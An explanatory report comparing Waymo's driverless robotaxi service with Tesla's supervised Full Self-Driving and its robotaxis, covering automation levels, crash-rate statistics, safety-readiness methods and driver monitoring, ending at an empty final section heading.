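# Waymo's driverless cars and Tesla's supervised driver assistance: which approach takes the greater risk

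## How driver assistance differs from driverless operation, and where Waymo and Tesla stand

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla, the electric-car maker, sells its customers software that drives while they watch the road, and since January 2026 it has also run taxis with no employee inside. People disagree about which company takes the greater risk with the public. They dispute whether Waymo removed the driver sooner than it had to, to gain data and grow, and whether Tesla's imperfect assistance, used in far more cars, prevents more deaths than it causes.

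### Who must act when the system errs

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering society whose standard defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere, in all conditions). Waymo operates at Level 4 and Tesla at Level 2. The difference between these two levels is who must correct the system's mistakes.

At Level 2, commonly known as driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, often for long stretches, but the person in the driver's seat must watch throughout and step in at once when needed, with or without a warning. If the car fails to detect a lorry stopped across its lane, for example, the driver should see the lorry, notice that the car is not slowing, and brake. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. McDee (2025), in *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis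 hit trouble*, explains that Level 2 means a human driver must always be ready to take over.

At Level 4 nobody in the car has that duty, and a passenger may sleep. The system has to deal with the lorry, and it has to bring the car to a safe stop without help if a sensor fails or it can't handle the road ahead. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) places Waymo's system at this level and uses the company's term "rider-only" for driving without a human driver, either in the vehicle or at a distance. Tesla's word is "unsupervised". Level 3, where the system drives alone but can call a person back to the wheel with some notice, plays little part in the dispute.

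A car's automation level depends on who has the duty to act, and is a poor measure of how well the car drives. A Level 2 system that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still Level 2, because its maker has not committed to it working without a driver. Tesla's taxis run a version of the software in its customers' cars. Customers must catch the software's mistakes in their own cars, but nobody inside a taxi has that job when no employee is aboard.

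### The people in the car and outside it

Several arrangements lie between an owner who watches and an empty driver's seat, and news reports often blur them.

A safety driver is a trained employee who sits at the wheel and can take over immediately. Waymo, which calls them "specialists", uses safety drivers when it enters a city or tests a new vehicle. Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had one in every car in October 2026. A safety monitor usually sits in the front passenger seat and can stop the car but not steer it.

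When a Waymo car encounters a situation it cannot resolve, a remote assistance employee in the United States or the Philippines answers a question or suggests a path, which the car's software can accept or reject. In remote driving, an employee outside the car steers it, so safety depends on the data link and on that person's reactions.

The difference bears on any claim to have reached Level 4. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, cites five interventions by the company's remote operators in federal crash reports as a reason to doubt that its robotaxis are at that level. The number of interventions alone cannot show whether the robotaxis are at Level 4. A Level 4 service can use remote staff to advise its cars or to move a car that has already brought itself to a safe stop, but it cannot need them to steer cars out of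 danger in moving traffic.

Remote assistance also cannot do everything a safety driver does. It normally starts when the software detects a problem and sends a request. A person at the wheel can catch mistakes the software has not detected, such as missing a lorry.

### Where a system may drive

Every Level 4 service is limited to certain roads, places, speeds and weather conditions. Engineers call these limits its "operational design domain."

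The limits can shrink as well as grow. Waymo began to take some riders on freeways in November 2025, stopped from May to July 2026, and stopped again that November. The latest halt came because California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, after three of its cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another incident had involved police vehicles on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

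A Level 2 system doesn't need such a tight boundary, because the driver decides where to switch it on and is there to take over when it reaches its limits. Tesla's customers use FSD on freeways, in suburbs and in city centres, which is much of its appeal. FSD miles and Waymo miles are therefore often driven on different kinds of road.

### Why risk is counted per million miles

Researchers report crashes per million miles because a fleet that doubles its driving will have more crashes even if it drives no worse. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people would typically report to the police. The company added that fair comparisons have to account for road type, traffic, pedestrians, weather and hours of operation.

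Human crash rates vary greatly by place. Waymo's safety data page gives benchmark rates for people driving on comparable roads. On ordinary streets, excluding freeways, the benchmark for crashes causing injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A driverless car with three such crashes per million miles would have a clearly higher rate than people in Phoenix but less than half the rate of people in San Francisco.

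Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are rare, so a fleet has to drive many miles before its record is good evidence of how often it has them. The same page gives human drivers in Waymo's cities a rate of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, or one every 5 million miles or a little less. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one in three chance of driving 5 million miles without such a crash, and a one in twenty chance of driving around 14 million miles without one.

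The crash counts come mostly from reports required by the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. McDee notes that Tesla reported mainly on driver assistance until it launched its robotaxi service. Tesla now has separate crash records for its driver assistance and its robotaxis.

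### Waymo since 2009

Google began its self-driving car project in January 2009 with engineers who had built Stanford's entries in the US Defense Department's robot car races. It gave up an early attempt at driver assistance because the employees who tried it stopped watching the road. In October 2017 the project, by then a company called Waymo, started testing cars with an empty driver's seat in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo launched a ride service around Phoenix in December 2018, at first with safety drivers on many trips, and opened driverless rides there to the public in October 2020.

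Waymo's fleet took until early 2023 to drive its first million driverless miles. By the spring of 2026 it was covering more than 4 million a week, according to Waymo. Fortune (2026) reported over 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas in February 2026, and the service had passed 500,000 a week by October.

Waymo now enters each new city in stages. After trials on closed courses, its cars drive on public roads with a specialist at the wheel. They then run without the specialist, carrying only employees at first, then members of the public from a waiting list, and finally anyone who has the app. On July 8, 2026, Waymo announced that employee-only driverless operation would soon begin in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. Public rides began in San Diego and Tampa on September 1, and the service opened to everyone in both cities on October 14, about 14 weeks after the announcement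 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

### Tesla since 2015

Tesla started with driver assistance. In 2015 it gave its customers Autopilot, which could steer and keep its distance on highways while the driver watched. A year later its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that every new Tesla had the hardware for full self-driving, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis by 2020. In October 2020, the month Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, Tesla instead released FSD Beta, a test version for a small group of customers that extended driver assistance to city streets. Tesla later renamed it FSD (Supervised).

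Tesla still plans to improve its driver assistance until it no longer needs the driver. Waymo rejects that route. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls it a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top until you reach it. The companies also use different sensors. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras.

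Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. The fleet then grew slowly, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A few of the cars began carrying passengers without a monitor in January 2026. In August, Bonk (2026) reported signs in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors. By then Tesla had started unsupervised service in Dallas, Houston and three cities in Florida. In September it added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.

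### How large each operation is

Tesla now runs both kinds of system, so there are three operations to measure.

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act when the system errs | The system | The system; in the Bay Area, a safety driver | The customer at the wheel |
| Where | 15 US metropolitan areas (November 2026) | 8 cities in Texas and Florida, plus the Bay Area (November 2026) | Wherever customers drive, in the US and some other countries |
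| Cars | 3,871 (June 2026) | Over 1,300 (December 2026) | Customers' own |
| Miles | 271.3 million driverless, in five areas (to June 2026) | 10 million, perhaps including supervised ones (December 2026) | About 10 billion (May 2026) |

Counts of Waymo's cities vary. After Waymo launched in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. Waymo added Las Vegas later that month, and by mid-November Paoletto and Potter both reported 15. That total includes every area where some of the public could ride. Denver and Las Vegas took riders from a waiting list, while anyone with the app could hail a car in the other 13.

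The number of cities served is a rough measure of coverage because service areas vary in size. Tesla's unsupervised service covered about 690 square miles in Austin this autumn and 24 around Tampa. Waymo's service areas totaled about 1,890 square miles in October and had 11.3 million residents.

The most reliable ride figures come from California, where companies must report them to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, a large part of the company's total. He also finds that nearly half of the miles carry no passenger. Those miles belong in a crash rate because an empty car can still hit someone, although it has no occupants to injure.

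Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but not the newer cities. If the fleet kept driving 4 million miles a week, the total passed 350 million by the start of December.

Tesla's robotaxi mileage is harder to determine. In July the company reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Its robotaxis had by then driven about 2.4 million paid miles in all, most of them with an employee in the car. By October the unsupervised figure was over 3.3 million. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised driving. The unsupervised total is therefore between 3.3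 million and 10 million miles.

The size of the fleet is also uncertain. Kothari's figure of more than 1,300 cars comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that draws on public and crowdsourced data. The Texas register alone listed 1,958 Tesla vehicles on December 4, but it counts cars permitted to run driverless, whether or not they carry anyone.

Hawkins reported in *Tesla hits Musk's threshold for 'safe unsupervised' driving* that Tesla customers had driven 10 billion miles with FSD, the distance Musk had named as the condition for removing supervision. That is more than 35 times Waymo's total to June, but the cars still require their owners to watch the road.

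## Waymo's case: remove the driver once the system needs none

Waymo's leaders do not believe that people will keep supervising a car that drives well. They formed that view more than a decade ago, when Google was working on a driver-assistance system that it later abandoned.

### What Google's employees did at the wheel

Google wanted a car that would drive itself on motorways while its owner watched the road. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in a published speech that the team called this product "AutoPilot" (Waymo, 2019). Tesla later gave its own product nearly the same name.

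To see how people would use the system, Google lent Lexus cars to employees outside the project in the autumn of 2012, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay constant attention and knew that cameras were filming them. Chris Urmson, then the project's leader, said in his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road* that they also had two hours of training.

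The volunteers loved the system. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. A Porsche owner who had at first called the idea stupid decided everyone should have such a car, because people were terrible drivers.

The footage worried the engineers. One man, travelling at 65 miles per hour, turned round to get his laptop and again to find a cable so that he could charge his phone. Other drivers sent text messages or put on make-up. Krafcik said Google ended the project after a few weeks of testing, when a driver fell asleep at about 55 miles per hour. When Waymo first showed the videos publicly in 2017, Krafcik told reporters that such drivers struggle to take over because they have lost "contextual awareness", according to Gulf Times.

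The accounts differ on details. Krafcik dated the trial to early 2013 and said it involved dozens of employees. Urmson put the number at 100 in his talk and at 140 a year later, according to Fortune (2016). More importantly, the accounts consist of anecdotes and video clips, with no figures for how often or how long people looked away. The trial is good evidence that some people will stop watching despite training, a signed promise and a camera, but it doesn't show how common this was or whether these drivers were more dangerous than ordinary ones, who also text and doze. The accounts also don't mention an alarm for drivers who looked away, which many assistance systems now have. Later experiments on attention are a better guide to the size of the effect.

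### Why better assistance might not be safer

Google's engineers argued from what they had seen that people judge a system by its behaviour so far, so after some weeks without a mistake they trust it and find other things to do. When it errs, they need time to look up, work out what is happening and act. Google cited research from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. A car at 65 miles per hour covers nearly a third of a mile in that time. A system that fails to detect a stopped lorry gives no alert about it.

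Urmson put the conclusion in a sentence: "The better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get."

Better assistance fails to make driving safer only if the driver's attention falls at least as fast as the system improves. The rate of uncorrected errors is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the driver misses. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in a hundred, so one error goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If engineers improve the system to one error every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. If the driver misses only one in twenty, one error goes uncorrected every 200,000 miles, and the car is safer even though the driver is less attentive. Google's trial measured neither the decline in attention nor the improvement in the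 system.

Waymo concluded that either a person should actively drive, with technology that helps in emergencies, or the system should drive without needing anyone. In 2013 the project committed itself to the second option, partly because driver assistance does not help people who cannot drive. Urmson gave the example of a blind man whose journey to work took two hours by public transport instead of 30 minutes by car.

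Urmson gave two further reasons for thinking that driver assistance would not develop into driverless operation. First, he estimated that American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, while a self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. To match them, the system would have to get about 100 million decisions right between crashes. Second, the two kinds of system have to handle uncertainty differently. An assistance system would be unbearable if it braked for every pedestrian who might step off the kerb, so it has to wait until it is sure, whereas a self-driving car can slow down and take another look.

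Both points fit the assistance of 2015, such as automatic emergency braking, better than they fit FSD. Tesla's system also makes decisions continuously and controls the car's speed, so it can slow down when there is doubt about a pedestrian. The figure of 100 million is also too demanding, since a system can often correct a poor decision a fraction of a second later. The problem of trust applies to FSD as much as it did to Google's Lexus cars. Even so, Urmson accepted that driver assistance could save many lives until something better was available.

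### How Waymo decides that a car can go without a driver

Waymo had to predict whether its cars were ready to drive alone, because it had very little driverless experience when it opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives the total up to that September as 74,000 driverless miles, out of more than 20 million self-driving miles. At the human benchmark for ordinary streets in Phoenix, people would have about 0.14 injury crashes in 74,000 miles, so even a perfect record would have been almost no evidence that the cars were ready.

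Waymo makes what it calls a readiness determination for each new software version, major hardware change or large expansion. Removing the safety driver gets the most detailed review, because that person protects against anything the engineers have overlooked. The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive engineering, which allows some risk to remain if the company can justify it. The written justification is a safety case, which Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues define in *Building a credible case for safety* as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that a system is safe enough to go on public roads without a human driver.

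*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, gives the most detailed account of the decision. It lists twelve criteria. Some concern the machinery, including hardware faults and cyberattacks. Several concern the driving: the predicted crash rate against a human benchmark, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, obedience to traffic law, rare situations that could badly injure someone, and stops that block traffic. Others concern company procedures, such as how quickly staff resolve known risks. An employee responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board then decides.

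This list shows outsiders that Waymo asks sensible questions, but not how good the answers have to be. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, although Waymo has described elsewhere how it sets some of them. The Safety Board weighs the twelve results qualitatively, with no formula for combining them and no formal priority among the criteria, though Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a deployment in the past. A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they also work for Waymo. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

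### Predicting crashes by simulation

Waymo estimates what would happen without a safety driver by simulating it. Webb and colleagues describe two methods.

Engineers can test new software by running it through recordings of past drives. This covers enormous distances quickly, but the recorded traffic does not react. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording. Waymo therefore relies on "closed-loop" simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds to what its car does.

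In the second method, the new software drives on public roads with a safety driver, and engineers simulate only what would have happened without each takeover. Suppose the car starts to turn across a gap in traffic that the safety driver thinks is too small, and she brakes. The engineers simulate the software continuing from that moment and model what the oncoming driver would have done. If the cars collide in the simulation, the engineers estimate the crash's severity and include it in the predicted rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied one of these two methods to Waymo's driving on public roads.

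This second method is the more realistic because the software really was driving until the takeover. Everything after that is an estimate that depends heavily on the model of other people's behavior. If the simulated oncoming driver is better at getting out of the way than real drivers are, the predicted crash rate will be too low. Webb and colleagues acknowledge a fair amount of uncertainty in both how people would react and the human benchmark.

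Simulation is good at showing whether a new version handles known situations worse than the old one. Engineers can also invent scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, but they cannot count on thinking of the one that will cause a failure on the road.

### The driver who never looks away

Waymo also tests how well its software responds when someone else does something dangerous, such as running a red light. It compares the software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the hazard. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

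The engineers collect dangerous situations from crash records, studies that filmed ordinary drivers, and Waymo's own testing. They stage many of these situations on a closed track, using mannequins where a real pedestrian would be at risk, and build simulations from the sensor recordings. They then run both the software and the model driver through each simulation.

The model's reaction time comes from data on people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. It is shorter when a hazard appears suddenly than when it develops slowly. Waymo tests the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, an advantage no real driver has. To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar conflicts, so good results with cars cannot offset bad ones with cyclists. Waymo gives the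 model faster reactions when the conflict involves a pedestrian or cyclist, which makes those tests harder to pass.

This is a demanding benchmark. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the person responding to someone else's action. Waymo's chief safety officer wrote in 2023 that the company's software consistently outperformed an attentive human driver in these tests.

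But the test covers only conflicts that other road users start, not dangers the car creates itself, as when three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101. It also leaves out sensor failures and any second crash that follows when the car brakes hard or swerves into another lane. The engineers do not concentrate on situations that the model driver would easily survive, because those do not separate a good driver from a poor one. Yet software that beats the model driver in every emergency could still crash in an easy situation by missing an obstacle that any attentive person would see. Waymo looks for those failures with its other methods. The engineers also do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results do not give a crash rate.

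### What a gradual release can find

When the Safety Board approves a new version, it also limits the roads and weather in which the cars may use it, the speed of the rollout, the total mileage, and each city's share of that mileage. In a new city, these limits add to Waymo's usual practice of opening the service in stages, from employees to the general public.

The mileage limit works because expected harm is the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven. Suppose a new version had twice the human rate of serious crashes in Waymo's cities, or 0.42 per million miles, and the board limited it to 500,000 miles. It would be expected to have about 0.2 serious crashes. The limit would contain the harm, but there would also be about a four-in-five chance that no serious crash occurred and the version looked safe.

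A gradual release is therefore good for finding common faults, such as unnecessary stops, awkward pick-ups or repeated traffic violations, but poor for finding rare and severe ones before the fleet grows. Waymo's on-call engineers can restrict some or all of its cars at any hour, but this helps only after someone has noticed the problem. Although employees accept the risk of riding first, members of the public walking and driving nearby are exposed to it from the first day.

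Waymo now moves through the stages much faster than it did. In March 2026, its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said on the interview show Cheeky Pint that Waymo had taken about eight years to get from its first driverless operation to carrying public riders in four cities. It had just opened four more in a single day, he said. Nashville was then at the earlier stage, with cars running driverless but carrying no public riders.

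Dolgov says Waymo evaluates its system by condition, such as fog, snow, freeways and dense traffic, rather than city by city, and then checks which of those conditions a city has. If that is right, most of the evidence from Phoenix or San Francisco also applies to Nashville, and a short trial is enough. The risk is that a city differs in some way that nobody has thought to treat as a new condition.

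### The "false summit"

Waymo made its argument against Tesla's route most directly in August 2026, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, by Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software. The first two lessons are that cameras need help from lidar and radar, and that detailed maps are a valuable extra input. Three more concern the design of the AI. Waymo favours a few large models over many small ones, adds a separate layer that checks every planned path for collisions and broken rules, and uses models that handle both images and language to interpret unusual scenes. Another four deal with testing and improvement. Simulated traffic must react to the car, a second AI should criticise the driving, people must govern each release, and data from the fleet should feed back into training.

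The tenth lesson is that nothing can replace driverless miles, and that improving driver assistance alone makes a company look closer to driverless operation than it is. Thirumalai holds that only a system designed for driverless operation from the start can safely achieve it.

Dolgov said that an engineer can now retrain a general AI model for images and text to produce a path for the car, and that the result drives well in normal conditions. That may be enough for driver assistance, but it is still orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs, because each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work. Most of that work goes into things driver assistance doesn't need, such as a realistic simulator and an automated critic.

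Waymo's history supports him. Google's founders challenged the original team to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes around San Francisco, each without human intervention. The engineers did it within about a year, but the public had to wait another decade for a driverless ride.

Waymo's leaders have made different claims about whether driver assistance can become self-driving. Urmson compared the attempt to practising jumps in the hope of learning to fly. Dolgov, more cautiously, calls them "fundamentally two different problems" but says that work on one helps with the other, and he declines to say that a company cannot get from one to the other. His position is easier to defend now that Tesla carries passengers in cars with no employee inside, though this does not settle whether Tesla does so as safely as Waymo. Lambert, who thinks Waymo is well ahead, says he does not know whether the company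 is right about the false summit.

The tenth lesson is also in some tension with how Waymo itself began. More than 99% of its self-driving miles before the 2020 launch had a trained employee at the wheel, so supervised driving was evidently good enough to prepare the system for its first passengers. Waymo can reply that its supervisors were trained staff and that it designed the system to work without them, but that reply concerns how a company uses supervised miles and doesn't show that they lack value.

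### What only driverless miles reveal

Thirumalai values driverless miles because people and simulations can inadvertently smooth over unfamiliar situations. A safety driver who sees a confusing situation developing ahead may take over early, and then nobody learns how the car would have handled it. Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, made the same claim about the situations its cars meet and the reactions they encounter when driving fully autonomously. It added that driverless miles now far outnumber the manually driven miles the company once relied on for training.

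The claim is plausible, but neither post gives an example or a count of faults that only driverless operation exposed. If some dangers appear only after the safety driver has gone, no earlier review can have tested for them, so the first driverless miles in any new conditions carry a risk that Waymo cannot measure in advance. Favarò and colleagues come close to accepting this when they describe a company that is confident enough in its prediction to deploy and limits the remaining uncertainty by responding quickly when something goes wrong. Waymo considers the risk reasonable, given how many people human drivers kill, but someone could use the same facts to argue for keeping a safety driver in the car for longer.

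Waymo also has a commercial interest in the lessons. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt favour a company with years of testing and driving data. Rivals such as Tesla and the British company Wayve hope to catch up faster by using a single AI model that goes from sensor data to steering. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried such systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios considers the question unsettled because rapid progress in AI could still open a faster route. The standards may be right even though they suit Waymo. But if regulators counted only driverless miles, a newcomer would need to have driven without a human driver before it could show that it was ready to.

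## Tesla's case: imperfect assistance with a driver watching, in millions of cars

Traffic crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Tesla argues that its software can prevent some of those deaths now, even though it still makes mistakes, as long as an attentive driver corrects them. Because the software is cheap and runs in cars that people buy anyway, it can also reach far more roads than a taxi fleet. On this view, waiting for a company to perfect a driverless car would allow deaths that the software could have prevented.

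### Why a person and a system might do better together

The fullest account of this reasoning is *Article 39*, the evidence Tesla assembled when it asked European regulators for exemptions from their driver-assistance rules. Tesla argues that FSD should not be judged only by how well it carries out manoeuvres, because its safety "is not contingent on flawless performance". The company says the driver, the monitoring that keeps the driver attentive, and its training and warnings also contribute to safety.

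Some invented numbers show why this could work. Suppose a person driving alone misses one hazard in 100, and so does the software. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same hazard only once in 10,000. Even if the person relaxes while supervising and misses one hazard in ten, the pair still misses only one in 1,000, a tenth as many as the person driving alone. This is probably Tesla's best answer to Google's experience with volunteers who stopped watching.

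The real gain is likely to be smaller. Fog and low sun impair both cameras and eyes, so the two can fail together. Reuters (2026) reported that in May 2026 NHTSA was investigating at least nine incidents, one fatal, in which FSD failed in poor visibility. The software also creates hazards that a person driving without it would not face. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns owners that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions appear normal.

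### Musk's argument against delay

Musk made the moral case for early release in July 2016. Consumer Watchdog's *Elon Musk Tweet Hints About Tesla ‘Master Plan’* reports that news had emerged earlier that month of a fatal crash linked to a Tesla Model S, the first known death involving self-driving technology. Some people wanted Tesla to disable Autopilot. *Master Plan, Part Deux* (Musk, 2016) argues in response that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already significantly safer than a person driving alone. Musk wrote that it would be "morally reprehensible" to hold it back merely because Tesla feared bad press or legal liability.

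He had a point about the incentives. A crash with Autopilot switched on makes the news and may lead to a lawsuit, while nobody can identify the people it has saved. A company that considered only its own interests might hold back a useful system for too long.

Musk condemned only delay that protects the company, not delay to find out whether a product is safe, and he wrote that every release went through extensive internal validation. He also claimed a benefit only when the system is used correctly, but other people on the road need to know how safe it is as its owners actually use it.

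Musk's statistics were weak. He cited a US average of one death per 89 million miles and noted that Autopilot would soon have driven twice that distance. Over 178 million miles, a system as dangerous as the average car would have a 40% chance of causing one death or none, so a single known death was little evidence either way. Autopilot was also a system for highway driving, in fairly new cars, and both factors lower the death rate whoever is driving.

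### What FSD does and what it leaves to the driver

Unlike Autopilot, FSD attempts the whole journey. The driver enters a destination, and the software steers, changes lanes, turns at intersections, stops for traffic lights and reacts to pedestrians, on any type of road. A single neural network handles most of this. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, said in a talk that the network takes in video from eight cameras, sound, the route and the car's speed, and outputs steering and acceleration or braking (Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*).

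He showed a clip in which a car ahead skidded into a barrier. FSD had begun to brake before the impact, apparently because the other car was turning more sharply than a lane change required. Tesla chose the clip, so it does not show how often this happens, but it illustrates how constant monitoring could help a driver.

Tesla's owner's manual for New Zealand, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, tells drivers never to depend on FSD to decide whether to stop or continue at an intersection. It says they may have to intervene in construction zones, at complex intersections and on narrow roads with oncoming cars. They are also responsible for the car's speed, although the software sets it. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the version Dutch regulators approved could go up to 50% over the detected speed limit.

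Supervising the system is harder than it sounds. A car approaching a red light at 40 miles per hour covers nearly 60 feet every second, and the driver has to decide that it is braking too late while there is still room to stop. Drivers who wait to see what the system will do may run out of time, but they get little use from it if they always step in early. NHTSA is investigating Teslas that ran red lights on FSD, partly to establish whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*.

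### How Tesla checks that the driver is watching

A cabin camera monitors the driver. If the driver repeatedly looks away, a warning appears on the touchscreen. If the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car periodically prompts the driver to pull slightly on the steering wheel. Drivers who ignore these prompts get stronger warnings, and then FSD switches off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

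Tesla suspends a driver for one week after five strikeouts, but it forgives a strikeout if the driver goes three and a half days without another. A driver who ignored the warnings often enough to get a strikeout every four days would never be suspended.

In a manual from April 2025, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while FSD was engaged, but by May 2026 it required only that they remain attentive and ready to take over. A software update in June 2026 improved the camera's tracking of the driver's gaze, including through glasses and in low light, to reduce unnecessary prompts to touch the wheel. This comes from *Tesla Admits Driver Monitoring Change Was Never Documented* by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories. Basenor adds that Tesla has made other changes to its monitoring without listing them in the release notes.

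This change seems reasonable, since a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of where a driver is looking. But if Tesla changes its monitoring without announcing it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a stricter or looser rule made drivers safer.

Musk has suggested that drivers may do more than the manual allows. In November 2025 he told shareholders that Tesla would allow drivers to text within a month or two. In December, when a customer asked whether the latest version permitted texting, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." According to Fortune (2025), safety experts pointed out that this was illegal. Tesla had not approved texting by late May 2026, and its New Zealand manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices. If the camera detects one, the car displays a reminder to pay attention.

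Tesla offered European regulators some evidence that its monitoring works. Of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after an attention warning, though that is still almost 13 million. The figure also depends on the same camera that issues the warnings, so a driver who is daydreaming with eyes on the road is counted as attentive. In a separate study, Tesla found that over 90% of drivers in its European engineering cars made at least one visual check, such as a glance at a mirror, before the car crossed the lane line. Tesla concluded that FSD does not make drivers complacent, but people who drive test cars for the company are a poor guide to how its customers behave.

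In the same application, Tesla asked permission for the car to begin manoeuvres even when the monitoring system has found the driver inattentive. That request seems inconsistent with the argument that FSD is safe partly because the driver is paying attention.

### How customers' driving becomes training data

Tesla also uses its customers' cars to improve the software. Elluswamy said the fleet could produce 500 years of driving data every day, most of it dull. Tesla therefore selects short clips of unusual events, such as a school bus stopping or a fire engine crossing the road.

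Data labelers in a Utah office mark examples of good and bad driving in these clips and refer problems to engineers. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla had about 300 staff there by mid-2025, and that a group in Palo Alto, informally known as the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians.

When a driver takes over, engineers can use the recording to test later versions of the software. In one example Elluswamy gave, a driver intervened because the car had passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog. Tesla recreated the scene with a second neural network, which generates the camera footage that would follow each action the car takes. In the recreated scene, the newer software gave the pedestrian more room. The scene left out a stop sign, which Elluswamy considered unimportant in this case, but engineers have to judge whether each such omission matters.

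Waymo does something similar with its safety drivers' takeovers, but Tesla has many more miles to draw on. Its customers drove over 4.39 billion miles with FSD in one 12-month reporting period, according to Teslarati. An event that occurs once every 100 million miles would happen about 44 times in that distance, compared with about twice a year in Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week.

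More examples do not guarantee steady progress. Former labelers told Reuters that each update improved some behaviours and worsened others, and that the distance between interventions rose and fell with no consistent trend in the months before the Austin launch. Crowdsourced data that Musk praised in January 2025 showed more improvement, with highway miles per critical intervention rising from 85 to 724 in about half a year (Fortune, 2025). Neither is a controlled measurement, because the labelers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, and drivers who volunteer data may not be typical.

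The clips also come from situations that endangered other people. Two former employees described footage of drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks. Two others recalled Teslas on FSD nearly hitting children. Reuters did not see the videos. If the accounts are right, Tesla, too, exposes the public to risk while it gathers data, and it relies on customers rather than trained employees to prevent harm.

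### Cost and reach

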